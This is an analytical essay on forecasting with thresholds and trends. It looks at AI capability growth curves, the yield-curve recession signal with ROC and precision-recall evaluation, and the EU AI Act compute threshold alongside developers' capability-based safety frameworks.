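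Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and estimated its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is not rigorous, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas they minimised errors in the horizon itself. Their method gives most weight to the few models with the longest horizons.

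Later results test the S-curve better than its fit to past data does. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In the data used for the fit, leading models had horizons of about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and 2.3 hours in August, so the ceiling should be between three and five hours. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is above that range. The simple S-curve therefore failed to predict the next few months of data, although it had fitted the earlier data much more closely than the exponential had.

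Ge and colleagues prefer a second model to the curve, which they did not intend as a forecast. The second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason at length. Basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026, after which progress slows unless developers find something new. METR's tasks became too easy to show a slowdown just when this model predicts one. Epoch's index should still show it, because a plateau in ability would flatten the index too. The index's score of 167 in September 2026 was slightly above trend, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then, but three months after the inflection point is a short time to see one.

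### What forecasting panels expected

Human forecasting panels have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a tournament that FRI, the institute behind ForecastBench, began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. One surprise does not prove bad calibration, but *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI's paper on a newer expert panel, also concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

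These errors resemble those of the energy experts, and in both fields a trend fitted to the long-run record was also too slow. Comparing panels and trends fairly would require forecasts of the same quantities made on the same dates, and hardly any exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models drafted under human direction, finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. The forecasts that attract the most attention are the furthest from resolving. Between two surveys a year apart, researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and nobody can yet score either date.

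Sarma and colleagues also argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but these methods are less independent than that implies. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all see the same new AI systems and benchmark results, so one misleading run of results could shift all their forecasts together.

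### Separating the milestones reached on time

Milestones on a single series cannot show whether a trend rule discriminates. Suppose someone had asked in December 2025 whether the best score on Epoch's index would pass 160, 165 and 170 by 3 September 2026. It passed 160 and 165 but not 170. The slope of 15 points a year predicts all three outcomes correctly, while the slope of 8 wrongly predicts that the score would not pass 165. Both slopes have a perfect AUC, as would a randomly chosen one, because any rule gives a lower score a better chance of being passed than a higher one.

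A useful test needs milestones from many different series, such as those for transistors and milk. AI has many benchmarks but few independent trends. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and the two series sped up at about the same time in 2024, so they are better treated as two measurements of one trend. Individual benchmarks test the same models and usually reach their ceilings within a few years, so they add fewer separate cases than there are benchmarks.

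Missed milestones are also scarce. In one case, the best model fell about six points short of the score that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for SWE-bench Verified. In most of the other tests, progress was on time or early. With so few misses, always answering "yes, on time" would be highly accurate, just as always answering "never a tornado" was.

Researchers could improve on this by listing milestones on unrelated tasks and choosing dates by which extrapolation predicts that models will reach about half of them. If models reached thirty and missed thirty, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.06. That would rule out chance only if the sixty outcomes were independent, and a single breakthrough could let models reach many of the milestones.

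The hardest question for users is when a trend will change. A trend rule has an AUC of 0.5 on that question, as in the example of the growing towns, so continuous reforecasting could have an advantage. A forecaster who raised her estimates when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 would have beaten a trend line fitted that month. But that is only one acceleration, and a fair score would also have to include every forecaster who raised her estimates after a release that did not change the trend.

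## Whether an inverted yield curve still predicts recessions

Economists have a threshold rule for one kind of turning point, the end of an economic expansion. The rule is to expect a recession within a stated period after the yield curve inverts. The yield curve is a graph of the interest rates at which the US government borrows for different lengths of time. It normally slopes upward because investors usually want more interest for lending over ten years than over three months. The term spread is a long-term rate minus a short-term rate, and the curve is inverted when the spread is negative.

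The Boston Fed's *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve* gives two main reasons why an inverted yield curve might predict recessions. First, the Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, raises short-term rates to fight inflation, which slows the economy. Long-term rates rise less because investors expect the Fed to lower rates later. Second, investors who foresee a downturn buy long-term bonds, which pushes long-term rates down. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) adds that banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they have less reason to lend when the curve is inverted.

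### The record before and after 2022

The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018) tests the rule that a recession begins within two years after the ten-year rate falls below the one-year rate. The rule predicted all nine recessions since 1955, between 6 and 24 months ahead. Its one false alarm came in the mid-1960s, when the economy slowed without an official recession. Phillips uses the three-month rate instead of the one-year rate and counts eight recessions from 1969 to 2020 with no false alarms. *Does the yield curve tell us a recession is coming soon?* (Smith, 2024) reports one false alarm in eight or nine inversions, depending on how one counts.

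The count of false signals also depends on how long an inversion must last to qualify. Estrella and Trubin, in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, found no false signals in monthly averages from 1968 to 2006. But the spread was negative on 100 days in months when the average was not negative.

The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022 and below the three-month rate that October, according to NBC Los Angeles. Phillips dates the second inversion to November and reports that it lasted until 2025, with no recession. The two-year deadline for a recession passed in late 2024 if it is counted from the start of that inversion. But the curve was still inverted then, so someone who counts two years from each negative reading could keep waiting until 2027.

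The labour market did slow in 2023–2024, and the algorithm in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), which detects recessions from labour-market data, wrongly classified the slowdown as a recession. As in the 1960s, the yield-curve rule may have signalled a real slowdown that fell short of a recession. It still counts as a false alarm, because the rule's users had predicted a recession.

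### How far one failure should move belief

A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, after *s* successes in *n* inversions, the estimated chance that a recession will follow the next inversion is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes in nine give 9/11, or 82%. Adding the failure of 2022 gives 9/12, or 75%. The table shows this estimate and two others, with 95% intervals.

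| Inversions counted | Before the 2022 failure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier false alarm | 8 of 9: 82% (55–97%) | 8 of 10: 75% (48–94%) |
| Phillips's count, from 1969 | 8 of 8: 90% (66–100%) | 8 of 9: 82% (55–97%) |
| Only those since the late 1980s | 4 of 4: 83% (48–99%) | 4 of 5: 71% (36–96%) |

The failure lowers the main estimate by seven points, far less than the width of either interval. It wasn't very surprising, since an 82% success rate implies a failure almost one time in five. The last row has the fewest cases, but it is the fairest test because economists derived the rule partly from earlier recessions and began promoting it in the 1980s.

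A 75% success rate should be compared with the base rate. The New York Fed's *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) reports twelve recessions since the Second World War, or one every 64 months on average. If recessions were equally likely to begin in any month, about 31% of two-year periods would include the start of one. By that comparison, a recession is still more than twice as likely after an inversion.

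### Turning the spread into a probability

The threshold rule treats a spread of −0.1 percentage points the same as one of −3. A probit model instead converts the spread into a probability:

probability of recession = Φ(a + b × spread)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so the answer is always between 0 and 1. Estrella and Trubin obtained *a* = −0.6045 and *b* = −0.7374 by fitting the model to US recessions from 1959 to 2005. Their spread is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate.

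| Spread (percentage points) | Chance of being in recession twelve months later |
|---|---|
| +3 | 0.2% |
| +1 | 9% |
| 0 | 27% |
| −1 | 55% |
| −2 | 81% |

These chances are lower than the rule's 82% partly because they refer to a single month rather than any time in the next two years. The probit ranks months in the same order as the spread, so it has the same AUC.

The New York Fed post uses a similar model to estimate the chance of a recession starting within a year. On 15 April 2025 the estimate was 51%, with a 68% interval of 39% to 64%. A second version, which adds the gap between the three-month rate and its three-year average as a predictor, gave 75%, down from 83% about eighteen months earlier. No recession followed, so the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.26 and the second 0.56. The added predictor had raised the model's probabilities before past recessions, but it also made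 this false alarm worse.

Economists who revised their forecasts did better. According to Smith, economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of a recession within a year above 60% in early 2023 and below 40% by January 2024. Their squared error fell from more than 0.36 to less than 0.16, while the curve stayed inverted. They were responding to falling inflation and strong growth, which the rule does not take into account. This episode clearly favors continuous reforecasting, but it is only one case.

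### ROC and precision-recall curves

A forecaster can set the threshold at values other than zero. The ROC curve covers every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. A precision-recall curve also covers every threshold, but it plots the hit rate, also called recall, against precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, instead of the false-alarm rate.

In *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, Lahiri and Yang (2023) plotted ROC and precision-recall curves for the daily spread between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields from January 1962 to November 2021. They counted a warning as correct if a recession began within twelve months.

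| Warn when the spread is at or below | Hit rate (recall) | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 25% | 36% |
| 2.91 | 100% | 85% | 15% |

The AUC is 0.913, which looks excellent. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.585. An indicator with no skill would score 0.133, because 13.3% of the days were followed by a recession within a year.

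The third row shows why the curves give such different impressions. A false-alarm rate of 25% sounds tolerable, but there were 13,714 quiet days, so it means 3,425 false alarms, against only 1,939 correct warnings. Almost two warnings in three were wrong. In general,

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

With the same hit and false-alarm rates, precision would be 79% if half of all days preceded a recession, and under 4% if only 1% did.

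ROC and precision-recall curves can rank two indicators in opposite orders. Suppose ten of 100 months precede a recession. Indicator A ranks five of those ten above every other month and scatters the other five evenly through the rest. Indicator B gives its 18 highest ranks to months that don't precede a recession, and the next ten to the months that do. B has the higher area under the ROC curve, at 0.80 against 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.60 for A and 0.22 for B, because B's first 18 warnings are all false. A company that would lay off staff after a warning should therefore prefer A, while B is better for a regulator whose priority is not to miss a recession.

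Lahiri and Yang conclude that ROC exaggerates the yield curve's predictive value. It does for someone who reads the AUC of 0.913 as the chance that a warning is right. But AUC is better for comparing periods because, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, it doesn't change just because recessions become rarer. Both areas are also less certain than one might expect from almost 16,000 days of data, since those days cover only eight recessions. Treating the record as 8 recession years and 52 years without a recession gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.07.

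They also find that the spread has not lost predictive power in recent decades, "provided the optimum values of threshold are used". But the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from 0.21 for data up to July 1989 to 0.91 for data up to February 2019. With the threshold kept at 0.21, the hit rate falls from 77% in the shorter record to 62% in the longer one, and the false-alarm rate falls from 13% to 8%. The fixed threshold therefore discriminated less well over the longer record, and some of the refitted threshold's success comes from hindsight.

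Their data end before the 2022 inversion, but its effect on the AUC can't have been large. None of the roughly 1,000 trading days from December 2021 to September 2025 preceded a recession within a year. Even if the yield curve had signalled a higher risk on all of those days than on any day that did precede a recession, the AUC would have fallen only to 0.85. Precision is more sensitive, and counting roughly 25 months of inversion as false alarms lowers it from 63% to about 48% at a threshold of zero. A sixty-year average can hide a recent failure, and the AUC can't be calculated for the years since 2022 alone because they contain no US recession.

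### A test on eight countries

Data from other countries can supply some of the missing recessions. In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, a 2026 guest post on the economics blog Econbrowser, Chen tested the spread in the United States and seven other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Chen fitted probit models to monthly data from 1995 to 2021 and scored their twelve-month forecasts for 2022 to early 2026. One model used the spread alone, another added the short-term interest rate, and another added the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

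Adding the debt service ratio improved the Brier score in Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and worsened it in France, Germany and Japan. Five improvements out of eight are weak evidence, since eight coin tosses would produce at least five heads 36% of the time. The results aren't independent either, because the same global inflation affected all eight countries, and every curve inverted in 2022 except Japan's.

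Chen's benchmark is a constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. The best models generally scored well below that, which Chen takes as a sign that they contain useful information. But 50% is a poor forecast of a rare event. If a country is in recession 10% of the time, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. In the United States, where no recession occurred during the test, a constant 10% would have scored 0.01, and a constant 0% would have scored a perfect 0. A model that scored 0.15 would therefore beat Chen's benchmark but do much worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

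The American improvement is also hard to interpret. When no recession occurs, any variable that lowers the forecast improves the score, whether or not it carries information. The spread-only model had predicted a high chance of recession in 2024, and adding the debt service ratio lowered that prediction. American borrowers may have been less vulnerable, but the test can't distinguish this from a lucky adjustment. The test would be much more informative if it compared each model with the base rate from the fitting period and reported AUC for the countries that did have recessions.

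### Chance, a structural break or a longer delay

The simplest explanation for 2022 is that nothing changed and the rule failed by chance, as it did in the 1960s. The economist Scott Sumner (Econlib, 2024) suggests that chance also explains some of the successes. Inversions tend to come late in an expansion, when a recession may be due anyway, so a base rate of 31% is too low. If the right figure were 50%, a useless indicator would succeed at least eight times in ten about 5% of the time. Sumner also attributes the 2020 success to "dumb luck", which is hard to dispute, since the 2019 inversion preceded a pandemic. Dropping that case lowers the estimate after the 2022 failure only from 75% to 73%.

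Alternatively, a structural break may have weakened the link between inversions and recessions. Engstrom and Sharpe, in a Federal Reserve (2022) note, show that a related spread covering only the next year and a half closely mirrors what investors expect the Fed to do. Investors expect rate cuts when they foresee a recession, but they may also expect cuts when inflation is high and they think it will fall without a recession, which is roughly what happened after 2022. If an expected fall in inflation explains the inversion, the yield curve for inflation-indexed bonds should have inverted much less.

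Changes in the term premium, the extra interest that investors demand for lending long-term, could also make inversions a less reliable signal. Heavy demand for long-term bonds from pension funds can shrink the premium and invert the curve even if nobody expects a downturn. The economist Menzie Chinn tested this at Econbrowser in March 2024 by subtracting an estimate of the premium from the spread. The adjustment hardly changed how past inversions lined up with recessions.

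One failure is only moderate evidence that the rule has stopped working. If a working rule succeeds 82% of the time and a broken one succeeds at the base rate of 31%, failure is 69/18, or 3.8, times as likely when the rule is broken. That would raise a 10% prior probability that the rule is broken to about 30%. Lahiri and Yang describe a large earlier literature claiming that the spread stopped working after the 1980s, but inversions later preceded the recessions of 2001 and 2007.

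In March 2024, some forecasters still thought the recession was merely late. Chinn pointed out that the 2007 recession had begun about a year and a half after the curve inverted, and that about as much time had passed since July 2022. That view was reasonable then, but by the end of 2024 the delay was longer than any in the record. Some investors switched to a new rule, that the recession comes once the curve stops being inverted. Chinn tested this rule in another Econbrowser post in January 2025. The rule had almost no explanatory power (a pseudo-R² of 0.023, where 0 means none), missed the recessions of 1960 and 1990, and predicted one for April 2025 that never came. Extending the deadline also makes the rule easier to satisfy by chance. If a recession starts every 64 months on average, a randomly chosen date has a 61% chance of being followed by one within five years.

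### When the central bank acts on the warning

Sumner also argues that an infallible recession indicator can't last. The Fed wants to prevent recessions, so if it trusted such an indicator, it would change its policy whenever a warning appeared and make the recession less likely. A warning that helped prevent a recession would then look like a false alarm. Hospital risk scores have the same problem when doctors successfully treat the patients the scores flag.

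By cutting rates after inversions, the Fed can completely hide the yield curve's value as a recession indicator. Suppose the curve inverts in 10 of 40 periods. If the Fed ignores it, a recession follows 8 of those inversions and 6 of the other 30 periods. If the Fed cuts rates after every inversion and prevents 6 of the 8 recessions, the recession rate is 20% whether or not the curve inverted.

| | Fed ignores the curve | Fed acts on it |
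|---|---|---|
| Recessions after an inversion | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Recessions in other periods | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A statistician who saw only the second column would conclude that the curve was worthless. If the Fed stopped watching the curve as a result, the six recessions would return. *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 1994) raises this problem in its subtitle, which asks whether forecasting regressions can show how useful an indicator is to policymakers.

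The explanation doesn't fit 2022 well. A Fed trying to prevent the recession that the inversion signaled would have cut rates soon afterward. Instead, the Fed raised them again in 2023 and kept short-term rates above long-term ones for about two years. It may have raised rates less than it otherwise would have, but we can't tell from the public record of rates.

Earlier episodes fit better. The Fed cut rates twice in the third quarter of 2019, while the curve was inverted. Western Asset (2019), an investment firm, had expected cuts partly because of "the interest in avoiding actual curve inversion". The cuts might have prevented a recession, but the pandemic caused one anyway, so the episode counts as a success for the rule. The Boston Fed note reports that in 1984 the Fed tightened policy sharply, reversed course fairly quickly and avoided a recession. The note treats this as a false signal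 from a different indicator, the gap between the Fed's rate and its estimated neutral level. The reversal may explain why the signal was false.

People can also make a bad indicator look good by acting on it. If companies stop hiring because they expect an inversion to bring a recession, they may help cause one, and the curve would then predict recessions only as long as people believed in it.

To tell whether the central bank prevented a recession or the signal was uninformative, researchers need to know what the bank would have done without the warning. Minutes and staff forecasts may show whether officials cut rates because of the curve or for other reasons. Researchers could also look for inversions that no central bank could fully respond to. For example, the European Central Bank sets one policy for the whole euro area, so it can't cut rates for Italy alone. If inversions in individual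 euro countries reliably precede recessions there, while those in countries with their own central banks do not, prevention becomes more plausible, because a broken indicator should fail in both groups.

Determining whether the rule has stopped working or only missed by chance mostly requires more inversions. Three correct predictions in a row would be about 19 times as likely if the rule still works than if it doesn't, but at the past rate of inversions they would take roughly twenty years.

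The yield curve may soon invert again. After the Fed raised rates in September 2026, the gap between the ten-year and two-year rates shrank to 0.17 percentage points, according to The Business Times' *The bond market is getting closer to sounding alarm on economy*. Yet Phillips reports that the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates was about one point and rising, which implies only a 9% chance of recession in Estrella and Trubin's model. Traders expect further increases, and that expectation raises the two-year rate long before the three-month rate. If only the two-year spread inverts, only the version of the rule that uses it will predict a recession. Past accuracy hardly helps in choosing between the versions. The San Francisco Fed's *Information in the Yield Curve about Future Recessions* (2018) found AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89 for four spreads, with the three-month version only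 slightly ahead. The next inversion will count as a test only if forecasters name the spread and the deadline before it happens.

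## Whether compute and capability thresholds still separate AI models

Regulators and AI developers use threshold rules to predict whether a new model could cause serious harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. Developers' safety frameworks use capability tests and require extra safeguards for models with specific abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Training compute and test scores keep rising, so a threshold that once singled out a few models may eventually put every new model in the same category.

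### What the European threshold predicts

The Act uses the 10²⁵ figure as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The category covers the most advanced models "at that point in time", according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), so its membership may change. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, in addition to meeting the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all providers (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

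The Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a way to reassess individual models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category (the European Commission's *Article 52*). The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. A Commission panel of outside experts advises on classification and alerts officials to new risks.

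Under the Act's text, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The preamble, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" and says thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk. This resembles monitoring a rule and replacing it when it fails, but neither passage specifies which errors to count, how many are too many, or when the Commission must act.

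The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported at the news service MLex that it would brief governments that September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026. Yet in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

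An amending law in July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary step.

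### Counting the models above the line

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. Many developers don't publish their compute, and Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred several others from benchmark scores. That method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute, so Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each listed at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could easily be below the threshold. The inferred figures also can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because Epoch derived them from those scores.

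Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the compute threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the world's AI compute grows about fourfold a year, and divided the share used for training among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% interval is 103 to 306 models, with a median of 165. They also considered a relative threshold, which would cover new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. The table gives their medians, and its third column shows the year-to-year change in the second column.

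| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | New that year | New models above the relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

The headline figure of 165 overstates the change somewhat, because it still includes GPT-4 and other models that few people will be using by then. The yearly figures are a better guide because they count only new models. In 2025, about one and a half times as many new models exceed the fixed threshold as the relative one, and in 2028 about three times as many. If "most advanced" means within a factor of ten of the largest, around two-thirds of the new models above the fixed threshold in 2028 won't qualify.

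When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, all 24 observed counts fell within the 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this wasn't a proper backtest. Well-calibrated intervals would also have missed about two of the 24 counts. The forecasts can't be used directly as counts of regulated models, because some models will never be offered in Europe and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have their own duties.

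Raising the threshold tenfold would help for about two years. Kumar and Manning expect 47 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2027, close to the 45 they expected above 10²⁵ at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from 10 models (cautious) to 80 (aggressive).

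A relative threshold keeps the number of models above it steady but can select the wrong ones. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only six used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, xAI's Grok-3. Those six include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, released in the same month as Grok-3. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain enough that it might have qualified, but a regulator would have faced the same uncertainty.

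Whether the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still discriminates between models depends on which models one compares. Epoch's database contains over 3,700 models, and almost all of them are below the threshold. It separates the largest language models from the rest very well, but that is an easy distinction to make. It is little help in deciding which of this year's leading models needs the closest attention, since they are probably all above it.

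### Whether compute still ranks capability

The threshold works only if models with more compute are also more capable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how stable that relationship is, using about 7,000 versions of language models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the paper fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. The curve shows roughly the best score developers can get with that much compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, that score is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

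Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. A curve set far too high would also pass this check, because the share can never exceed 100%. They also report a stricter score that penalises a curve for being too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks, this score was 21% better for the compute curve than for a flat line that ignored compute. No curve could reduce the score to zero, so the 21% may understate how much compute explains. But the result falls well short of establishing the "nearly deterministic" relationship they claim for the four stable benchmarks.

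In mathematics, the best score attainable at a given scale kept rising. In a separate analysis of model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the mathematics benchmark, it rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A size or compute threshold chosen early to catch models with strong mathematical ability would now miss many of them. Whether it would also miss dangerous models depends on whether their abilities are more like mathematics or knowledge, which none of the six benchmarks measures.

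Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and few of those are anywhere near 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve also describes the best models at each level of compute and doesn't rank individual ones, which limits its use for deciding how risky a particular model is. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to know how capable a model with that much compute could be.

New training methods are the main reason for the drift. In a joint article with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says that when EU officials drafted the Act, 90% to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since added reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems correctly. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions and 95% in mathematics, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch's best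 guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. If so, training compute barely distinguishes two models that differ greatly in ability.

Other methods leave much of the relevant compute uncounted. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. A regulator who counts only the compute used to train the student could therefore underestimate its ability. Developers also use compute to run models that grade other models' answers during training, and tools such as web search improve performance after training. The Act does count compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the American executive order with a similar threshold did not.

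GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In an AUC calculation, the two models count as one pair ranked in the wrong order, and a compute threshold set between them would have covered the weaker model and excluded the stronger one. One pair doesn't show that compute has stopped ranking models in general. Epoch expected the exception to be temporary because reasoning training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget.

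### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults but argue that the threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that before training starts, developers decide roughly how much compute to use, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it means much the same thing at different companies. Regulators can therefore use compute to get months of warning, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. A study by Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training.

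False alarms in a first filter do limited harm as long as the next step clears them. Suppose a filter selects 48 models and an evaluation finds that 15 need extra safeguards. The providers of the other 33 have had to do some paperwork and perhaps accept a delay. If the filter misses a sixteenth model that needs safeguards, nobody evaluates it. Whether a threshold works as a first filter therefore depends much more on how many dangerous models fall below it than on how many harmless ones are above it.

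The second step also depends on having the capacity to carry it out. The unit that would evaluate models for the Commission had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If the number of new models above the threshold doubles and the staff doesn't, each evaluation will be less thorough, and the extra false alarms will take time away from evaluating dangerous models. Auditing is also possible but not yet established practice. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute and test results.

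### Levels in developers' safety frameworks

Capability thresholds are closer than compute thresholds to what regulators and developers fear. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capability in biology and chemistry as giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, "Critical" capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has similar levels, each tied to safeguards. The definitions are fixed in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a model meets them.

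Several of these judgements were precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for its third level of protection, but it applied that level because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*).

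On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical, in cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at that level, and it began a limited release two days later. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), however, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although it said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

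"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has been shown". It raises both the hit rate, since a dangerous model is unlikely to go unflagged, and the false-alarm rate. This can be sensible when a miss would do far more damage than a false alarm, as with a biological attack. But whether a model meets the standard also depends on the quality of the tests. If evaluators have no test that a strong model would fail, they can't rule anything out, and every new model reaches the level by default.

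The frameworks are therefore less fixed than the 10²⁵ rule. Each company commits to its threshold definitions in advance, but it judges each model afresh against them, and it wants to sell that model. The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, so crossing one of its thresholds now commits it to less.

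### When every new model passes the test

In a hypothetical example, ten older models all fail a test and ten newer ones all pass it. None of the older models could actually help a novice build a weapon, but four of the newer ones could.

| Models compared | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 100% | 37.5% | 0.81 |
| The ten newer models | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The test still separates new models from old ones, so a laboratory that relies on one of the older models can reasonably skip the extra safeguards. But it doesn't help an evaluator decide which of the new models needs the strongest protection. Readers who saw only the AUC of 0.81 for all twenty models could miss this limitation.

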